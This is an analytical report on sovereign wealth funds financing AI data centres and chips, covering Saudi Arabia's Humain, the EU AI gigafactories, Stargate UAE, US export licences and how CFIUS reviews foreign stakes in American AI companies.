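PIF owns Humain, which it launched in May 2025 to build data centres in Saudi Arabia and sell AI services from them. Humain signs deals with foreign suppliers. IE University describes a partnership of about $10 billion with Google Cloud, a joint venture of the same size with the chip designer AMD, and further agreements with Nvidia and Qualcomm.

It is hard to tell from these headlines how much PIF itself will spend. IE University records the Google deal as $10 billion of PIF investment, but elsewhere calls it a partnership with Google Cloud, which suggests that Google might bear some of the cost. AMD and Humain said they would together invest up to $10 billion in 500 megawatts of capacity over five years. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would cost about $20 billion, so the announced sum probably excludes part of the cost.

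In October 2025, the state oil company Aramco signed terms to buy a large minority stake in Humain, with PIF keeping the majority. Humain will get new money for data centres only if it issues new shares. If PIF sells existing shares instead, the deal will mostly move an asset between two Saudi state entities. Either way, Aramco would share the risk and could become a large customer.

Public money probably makes more difference at Humain than at Anthropic. Few foreign investors were seeking to build gigawatts of computing in Saudi Arabia, so much of what Humain builds is likely to be capacity the country wouldn't otherwise have had. That also makes the project riskier, because Humain has to find customers, train staff and get American licences for its chips, and PIF doesn't have many private co-investors whose participation would suggest the price is reasonable. Qatar is trying a similar approach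 with more outside help, through a $20 billion venture split equally between its company Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield.

### How much of the money is sovereign?

IE University found 359 direct investments by sovereign funds, worth $404 billion, between July 2024 and December 2025. It classes 30 of them as AI, data centres or chips, worth $118.5 billion, or 29% of the total value. That comes to $79 billion a year, about a fifth of the $410 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on capital expenditure in 2025.

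The true share must be a lot lower, because the study mostly records the size of the whole deal. For the takeover of the games company Electronic Arts, it counts $55 billion, although PIF reportedly paid about $20 billion. In 23 of the deals, two or more sovereign funds invested together, and the study knows what each of them paid in only one, a purchase of part of a German electricity grid. The funds' share of the other deals has to be an assumption:

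| Funds' own share of the $118.5 billion | Their money per year | Compared with $410 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $79 billion | 19% |
| Half | $40 billion | 10% |
| A quarter | $20 billion | 5% |

The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) reports a higher figure from the data firm Global SWF of $66 billion for 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala and $6 billion from Kuwait. That would be 16% of the $410 billion. But the count includes "digitalisation" as well as AI, and it covers "sovereign owned investors", a group that usually includes public pension funds.

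The sovereign share for 2025 seems most likely to be 5–10%. The comparison is rough because the $410 billion omits Oracle, the GPU rental companies and all of China, and including them would lower the share. The share may have fallen in 2026. Gulf funds committed nearly $54 billion across all industries in the first half of the year. If 29% of that went into AI, it was about $16 billion, or about 4% of $370 billion, which is half of what the four American companies planned to spend that year.

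The databases also make mistakes in both directions. They miss a great deal, as Capapé acknowledges in a report by the Chinese news service 智通财经. His study counts only direct investments that somebody disclosed, which he calls "the tip of the iceberg". It leaves out these channels:

- Shares bought on the stock market. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, so it is a large shareholder in Nvidia and Microsoft, yet the study records no AI deals for it. Most such purchases give a company no cash. If the fund had bought 1.5% of the $50 billion of shares that Alphabet sold in early 2026, however, it would have supplied $750 million.
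- Money that funds give to outside managers, such as the private credit firms that lend to data centres.
- Bonds. A fund that buys Amazon's bonds is helping to pay for data centres too.

On the other hand, the study includes some money that never reached a data centre. It lists two OpenAI deals of $6.6 billion each, but in the second, in October 2025, employees sold their own shares to investors and OpenAI received nothing. It also counts $14 billion for Databricks, which mainly sells data software. The study gives a total of $56 billion for AI labs, but the deals it lists under that heading add up to about $48 billion.

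League tables of funds are even less reliable. IE University credits GIC with $106 billion of deals and PIF with $80 billion, for example, but it counts the full value of a shared deal for every participant. The funds' totals therefore add up to $496 billion, $92 billion more than the deals were worth. The study's summary describes MGX's $41.5 billion as "identifiable commitments", but according to its chapter on deals, this is the total size of the transactions MGX joined. MGX's $7 billion for Stargate is one of the few amounts in the list that the study describes as the fund's own.

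IE University looked at 1,171 venture deals with sovereign backing from 2020 to 2025. Only 3% were investments in future "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, before they reached that value. Another 16% were in companies that were already unicorns. Sovereign funds have backed 62% of private companies worth more than $50 billion, but only 7% of those worth $1 billion to $2 billion. This fits the funds' size, since a fund that wants to invest $200 million at a time can't put that much into a small start-up. As a result, they mostly add money to companies that private investors have already chosen, and may push up the price.

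### Is sovereign capital patient?

Fund managers and governments call sovereign money "patient", meaning that the funds can wait many years for a return and won't sell at the first sign of trouble. They do so with some justification. Kuwait's fund, for example, has no depositors who can withdraw their money. Its income also comes mainly from oil rather than AI, so in an AI slump it would be in a better position to keep investing than Nvidia, whose sales would be falling.

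The record in 2026 is encouraging so far. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) reports that Gulf funds invested $54 billion across 108 deals, a record for a first half, despite the war in the region. But large deals take months to negotiate, so some may have been nearly finished before the war affected budgets, and the second-half figures will be a better test of its effect on investment.

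GIC's promise to stay invested in Anthropic is weaker evidence. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported it the day after the shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. Keeping shares is easy when the price is rising, and early investors usually can't sell for several months after a listing.

Government withdrawals are the main threat to a sovereign wealth fund's ability to hold investments for the long term. Suppose a fund has $70 billion in data centres and unlisted companies and $30 billion in assets it can sell quickly. If oil income stops and the government needs $15 billion a year, the quickly sold assets will cover two years. In the third year, the fund will have to start selling its data centres or unlisted companies, perhaps while other oil states are selling theirs.

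Gulf governments have drawn on their state funds before when they needed money at home. Qatar brought back more than $20 billion in 2017 to support its banks when its neighbours imposed a blockade. Kuwait's authority manages two pools, the General Reserve and the Future Generations Fund. The government uses the first to cover budget deficits, and by early 2021 that pool had almost run out of cash after oil prices fell. The Future Generations Fund was much better protected. KKR did not say in its announcement which pool is paying for Helix, though this greatly affects how long the money can stay invested.

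War tends to raise the oil price, which helps any Gulf state that can still export. Kuwait and Qatar ship their oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz and have no pipeline around it, while Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi can send part of their oil by pipeline to other ports. The same war could therefore leave one state's fund with more to invest and force another's to sell assets.

Saudi Arabia has the strongest competing demands at home. *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* reports that the country planned to refocus its spending because of low oil prices and delays to its flagship projects. PIF had already become more selective. IE University counts 56 PIF deals in the 18 months to June 2024 and 20 in the following 18 months. Their total value rose from $28 billion to $80 billion, but excluding the Electronic Arts deal, it fell to $25 billion. A cutback could help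 Humain if Saudi leaders cancel building projects and protect AI spending, though it would hurt foreign companies hoping for PIF's money.

Mubadala also has to pay dividends to Abu Dhabi's government. IE University suggests that this is one reason it has moved into private credit, which pays interest regularly. A fund that needs cash each year may prefer lending to a data centre to waiting ten years for an AI lab to make a profit. Mubadala can still hold an investment for many years before selling, as it did with the GlobalFoundries shares it sold in 2026 after 17 years.

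The Vision Fund is the most useful precedent for AI. SoftBank raised nearly $100 billion for it in 2017 to invest in technology companies, including $45 billion from PIF and $15 billion from Mubadala. Much of the two funds' investment paid them 7% a year, so the Vision Fund owed regular cash to investors that were supposed to be patient. It lost heavily on companies such as the office rental firm WeWork. In early 2019 it also sold a stake of nearly 5% in Nvidia, whose later gains would have covered all of the fund's failures many times over.

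PIF and Mubadala stayed in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, as its terms required, but they didn't join the second, and SoftBank had to use its own money. Patient investors can keep what they own through a bad period and still refuse to put in more. For AI, new investment may matter more than holding on, because a data centre needs three or four sets of servers in the 20 years that investors can wait for the building to pay off. If Gulf funds kept their data centres in a slump but stopped financing new chips, the servers inside would become obsolete.

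Patience is therefore best judged separately for each pool of money. Norway's fund, GIC and Kuwait's Future Generations Fund are probably patient investors. PIF's support for Humain may also last, because Humain is part of a national plan, but PIF's investments abroad depend much more on the Saudi budget.

### The Santiago Principles

In 2008, a group of sovereign funds agreed on 24 voluntary rules, called the Santiago Principles, with help from the International Monetary Fund. Politicians in the United States and Europe had worried that the funds would use their shares for political ends. Under the principles, a fund should publish its purpose, its sources of money and its general approach to withdrawals. It should invest on economic and financial grounds and publicly disclose any other aims. It should not use secret government information to compete with private investors.

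A fund can follow all of the principles without revealing what it paid for any investment. The statements on Anthropic, Aligned and Helix omit the sovereign investors' individual shares, which the principles did not require them to include. Kuwait's investment authority has long supported the principles, but Kuwaiti law forbids its staff to disclose its holdings. No regulator checks compliance, and funds generally assess themselves.

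Membership of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, the funds' own association, is a poor guide to how open a fund is. The forum has 44 members, about 40% of the funds in IE University's ranking. Norway's fund is not a member, according to the study, but it publishes every share and bond it owns. PIF isn't a member either, though it has published a self-assessment that found its practices in line with every principle. The self-assessment provides some transparency, but it doesn't disclose what Humain has cost.

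The principles are also a poor fit for funds with mixed aims. They were a response to fears that governments would hide political motives behind financial ones. PIF and MGX are fairly open about wanting both a return and a national role in AI, so they can satisfy the rule on motives with a sentence in a policy document, but that sentence doesn't show how much return they gave up on a particular deal. IE University says the principles "were not written for this". IFSWF (2026), the funds' association, is working on an AI initiative for its members, which could be a chance to update the principles.

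The most useful addition would be a rule requiring funds to publish how much they themselves put into any deal worth more than $1 billion. IE University found only 72 such deals in 18 months, so the rule would create little paperwork. Some funds would object that rivals could learn their strategy, so the rule could let them publish a year late. Citizens would still find out where their savings had gone.

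## Does paying for computing bring control over it?

A government can publish every euro it puts into a data centre and still leave its citizens guessing how much say the money bought. Many governments now want "sovereign compute", which means computing capacity that a state can rely on and direct under its own law. Paying for a data centre doesn't guarantee that, because control has at least four parts:

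- owning the site, including the land, the building and perhaps the machines
- operating it, which means running the machines and managing the accounts that let users in
- having legal authority over the owner or the operator
- being able to replace the chips and software if a supplier stops selling them

Control over computing can be split among different parties. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. A state can fully own its data centres and still depend on foreign providers for chips.

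### One data centre, three switches

Suppose a state pays $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre in its own territory. An American company runs it, and the chips require a licence from the US government.

| | The state | The American operator | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | Can cut the power or close the site | Can lock every account | Can order the operator to stop |
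| Who decides its users? | Can reserve capacity by contract and ban users by law | Approves users day to day | Can bar users through licence conditions |
| Who can expand it? | Supplies land, power and money | Installs the new machines | Must license the new chips |

The data centre runs only while all three allow it. By spending $40 billion, the state gets some bargaining strength and the power to stop the site, but it can't keep the machines running on its own.

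An operator can lock users out in minutes, whereas a refused licence takes longer to have an effect. The chips already installed would keep working, probably for years, but the state couldn't replace them. If calculations per watt kept doubling with each generation, as they did with Nvidia's latest systems, a site two generations behind would do a quarter as much work as an up-to-date site on the same power.

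*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares computing with air power, where a country that buys foreign jets but can't build its own will always rely on a foreign supplier. The comparison is useful but understates the problem, because a fighter jet can fly for 30 years, while a server is due for replacement after five or six.

A state that seized the data centre would need engineers who could run the machines without the operator's software and passwords, and it would probably never get another licence. It would do better to plan for the operator's departure in the original contract, which could require the operator to train local staff, keep copies of the management software in the country and hand over the administrator accounts if it leaves. Those terms would cost very little compared with the chips.

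Abu Dhabi already has something close to this arrangement. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists a "sovereign AI cloud" there with more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. A government department owns the cloud, and the American company Oracle operates it. The listed budget is $3.54 billion, which would be extremely high for about 56 racks. That figure equals the 13 billion dirhams Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole government digital strategy, so the computing itself probably cost far less.

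### The models that disappeared in June 2026

A state also needs software to run on its machines, and the US government has shown that it can withdraw that too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

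Owning a data centre would not have helped a government that relied on those models, because Anthropic withdrew the models themselves. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states keep lawfully obtained model weights and enough computers within their borders to run them for sensitive work. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $4.5 million per rack, $100 million would pay for about 22 racks, or 1,600 GPUs. That is far too few to train a leading model but enough to run a good one for government staff.

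The fallback would be weaker than the model it replaced. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The gap matters to a state that wants AI to help defend its networks, but much less to one that wants to translate documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well behind the leaders, and that the adapted version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

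Using this power also gives allies a reason to avoid relying on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it access to GPS, even though they had been allies for decades. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might vanish overnight. CNAS concludes that Washington should make access to American AI more predictable. That may be difficult, because foreign governments would most need a promise of access in the kind of emergency in which an American president would want to break it.

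### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to measure foreign operation of data centres. It reviews 775 data centre projects outside the United States. In 2024 the researchers used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, including partnerships with large companies. They ran ordinary searches where they found nothing, and checked every entry by hand. The review covers 123 countries and about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

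A company counted as an operator if it ran a data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% |
| From another country | 12% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran few of the projects but many of the biggest ones. Their share was higher among projects that reportedly involved AI, at 27% of projects and 56% of investment. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

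The operator's nationality matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad, as well as over everything on its territory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require an American cloud company to hand over data it holds in another country. But Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control. The host state also has a claim, and the result depends on which government can enforce its orders and what the company decides to do.

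The unidentified operators are the largest gap in the numbers, but even if all of them were local companies, American operators would still have 48% of the investment and local ones 47%. The wording of the search is a more serious problem, because a question about sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies could easily miss private data centres that nobody described in those terms. China also publishes little about its computing. The list of presumed American operators includes Equinix, which often runs only the building while its tenants run their own servers and so would have more control over the computing.

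The review also estimates that Washington could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The calculation takes 54% as the share located in the United States and 48% as the share of the rest that American companies operate. It is very rough because the first figure comes from a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres, whereas the second comes from a sample of many kinds of project, some of them never built. It is reasonable to conclude that American operators matter a great deal, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

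### Sovereign projects with American parts

The Sovereign AI Index, a CNAS database, has a narrower scope and newer data. It covers only projects that a government backs with material public investment for national strategic reasons, and it leaves out the United States and China. By June 2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries. About three-fifths were infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, and most of the others were AI models.

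CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects openly involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for at least 45% of the infrastructure projects. Many entries don't specify the chips, so Nvidia's share could be higher, and the 37% of projects with no disclosed foreign partner may still depend on foreign technology.

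The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, but the spending totals are less useful because they mix money already spent with contracts, budgets and announced intentions. If other entries resemble the Abu Dhabi cloud, some also include non-AI spending.

Woodward and Rogoyski examine how several national programmes still depend on other countries. The Emirates depend on American chips, accept American export conditions and limit their cooperation with China. The EU imports its accelerators, India needs foreign capital as well as chips, and Kenya hosts foreign companies' platforms on foreign hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building leading models independently. Their analysis draws partly on the CNAS index, so the two sources shouldn't count as separate confirmation,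 but the dependence on imported chips is hard to dispute.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) stresses that the United States needs Asian factories too. But a country that buys finished racks has much less to withhold than the United States, whose companies rent out computing to the world.

### Europe buys hours

The European Union wants computing that Europeans operate under European law. On 30 July 2026, it opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories". The buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries purchase supercomputers together. Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors will build and run the sites. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public support as a commitment by public bodies to buy computing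 time as an "anchor customer".

The EU's planned AI gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion. Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Most of the public money has to come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026).

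Even the full €30 billion, about $34 billion, is modest for this industry. At $40 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 0.85 gigawatts, or about 120 megawatts for each of seven sites. Each site could hold roughly 60,000 to 70,000 GPUs. An earlier plan called for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each.

Delays in committing public funds are already holding up the AI gigafactory programme. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a deadline of 3 December for one part of the call and 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC extended the second deadline to give member states more time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. The sites are supposed to start work within 18 months of selection, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories'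 to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. If EuroHPC chose the winners in June 2027, the sites could start as late as December 2028.

A 2025 consultation drew 76 proposals for 60 sites. Lockwood describes a Bavarian bid led by the state government, with a public computing centre as operator, and a Nordic and Baltic bid led by Nokia. With operators like these, the US government would have no American cloud company on site to give orders to.

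But the chips would still be American. Bidders may buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to Quartz. Having three suppliers could help with prices and delivery, but it would do little if Washington restricted exports or TSMC stopped production. Export restrictions are plausible. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip imports for most countries, including some EU members. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, but the law that made it possible remains in force.

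Buying hours also gives governments less control than owning machines. A government can decide who uses the hours it bought, but the consortium can sell the rest to anyone the law allows. For a university or a small company, guaranteed hours may still be more useful than a public data centre that opens late. Taxpayers risk less if the government pays only for hours delivered.

### The Emirates buy access to American technology

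The United Arab Emirates chose to tie itself closely to American companies. In May 2025, the Emirati and American presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names the Emirati technology group G42 as leader of the consortium. G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, an arrangement very close to the thought experiment.

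The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of this gigawatt at $30 billion, nearly as much as the whole European programme. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the owner, G42. Microsoft, an American company, has held a minority stake in G42 since 2024.

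The partners planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that two buildings for that capacity were complete. Completed buildings may still lack chips or power, so this doesn't show that 200 megawatts of computing is in use.

The chips need American licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. If each of these counts as one GPU, they would fill about 490 racks and draw about 68 megawatts, a third of the capacity of the two buildings. G42 would need further licences to fill the rest itself. Otherwise its American partners would have to bring in chips under their own licences, which would give them a stronger claim to decide who used those chips.

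To get this access, the Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The White House said in 2025 that the Emirates would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own. Matching all five gigawatts would cost about $200 billion, but the Emirates might not pay all of it, because "finance" could mean supplying only part of the money. MGX, for example, has put $7 billion into Stargate, which on its own would pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt. The investments may also earn a good return, so not all of the money should be counted as a fee for chips.

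In 2026 Iran became a fourth party able to shut down data centres in the Gulf. Its attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. After the attacks, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video. The Straits Times reports that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings for the project, and would probably spread its later phases over several sites. G42 said work was going as planned.

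| | EU gigafactories | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cost | €30 billion ($34 billion) | $30 billion |
| Owner | Consortia of companies and public bodies | G42 |
| Operator | The winning consortia | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Chips | Mostly American | American, under US licences |
| Status in December 2026 | EuroHPC is still selecting builders | Two completed buildings for 200 megawatts |

The Emirates have got further by accepting American operators and conditions. Their state can deal with one national company and pay quickly, while the EU has to coordinate many governments and attract private investors. Europe should have more say over who uses its sites, but only if it builds them. A government that mainly wants AI services soon would probably prefer the Emirati approach, while one that fears the US could order its accounts locked should prefer the European approach and could start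 with a much smaller site.

### What a stake in an American AI company buys

Foreign states also invest in AI companies in the United States, which raises the opposite question of how much influence they gain there. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI in late 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An investment of $30 billion would buy 2% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in its stock market listing. A 2% shareholder can't choose the directors or decide which models the company releases.

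The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) checks foreign investments for national security risks. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the Defense and Commerce departments. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions for it, or refer it to the president, who can block it.

CFIUS reviews any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, which an investor can have with much less than half of the shares. Since Congress widened its powers in 2018, the committee can also review smaller stakes in businesses that develop critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. A large AI lab would probably qualify on at least one of these grounds. The committee can then review a small stake if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

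- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a role in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

A passive investor gets none of these. CFIUS rules exempt a stake of up to 10% of the votes if the investor holds it only as a passive investment, so the investor's rights matter as well as the percentage. A fund with 9% and no special rights could be exempt, while a fund with 2% and a board observer could face a review. A fund that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must also notify CFIUS before completing a deal that would give it 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses.

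A CFIUS review of G42's investment in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips, helped to delay Cerebras's planned stock market listing in 2024. The companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared it in March 2025. But G42 was also one of Cerebras's largest customers, and giving up its votes did not reduce the influence that came from its orders.

CFIUS doesn't usually review an ordinary loan, even if a company depends on it, unless the loan gives the lender rights like those of an owner. A foreign investor also doesn't normally need approval to build a new data centre, although buying land near a military base can bring the project under review. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether it examined a particular fund's stake.

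### Who depends on whom?

The security argument against foreign state money is that an investor can influence a company without voting rights. A lab that hopes for another $10 billion from a Gulf fund next year has a reason to keep the fund's government happy. It might lobby Washington to license chip exports to that country, or place more of its computing there than it otherwise would. Joint projects and staff exchanges could also spread technical knowledge, perhaps to a third country. American officials worried about this because of G42's earlier links with China.

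The counterargument is that the investor becomes dependent too. Its shares and data centres are in the United States, so Washington can freeze them, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A fund can't easily sell a large stake in a private company quickly. And if its government wants more chips, it could lose much more than the investment by quarrelling with Washington or the lab.

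Both sides of this argument are right that labs and funds depend on each other, but the dependence isn't equal. Suppose a fund offers a lab $10 billion, and the lab could raise the same sum from other investors by cutting its share price by 2%. Losing the fund would cost the lab about $200 million, so it has little reason to make a concession worth more than that. In 2026, investors were competing to buy shares in the leading labs, so few foreign funds could have demanded much. In a credit panic, the lab might find no other investor, and the fund could gain a great deal of influence for the same $10 billion.

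OpenAI could replace one investor much more easily than the Emirates could replace Nvidia. The obvious alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, but the Emirates have agreed to cut their AI ties with China. For now, Washington seems to have more influence over Abu Dhabi's computing than Abu Dhabi has over American AI companies.

That could change if the campus in Abu Dhabi grows. Its first 200 megawatts equal about 3% of the seven gigawatts that Stargate had planned in the United States, and OpenAI could manage without them. Five gigawatts would equal about 70%. If OpenAI came to rely on that much computing in the Emirates, the state that supplies the land and power could put pressure on the company without owning any shares, and CFIUS would have no investment to review.
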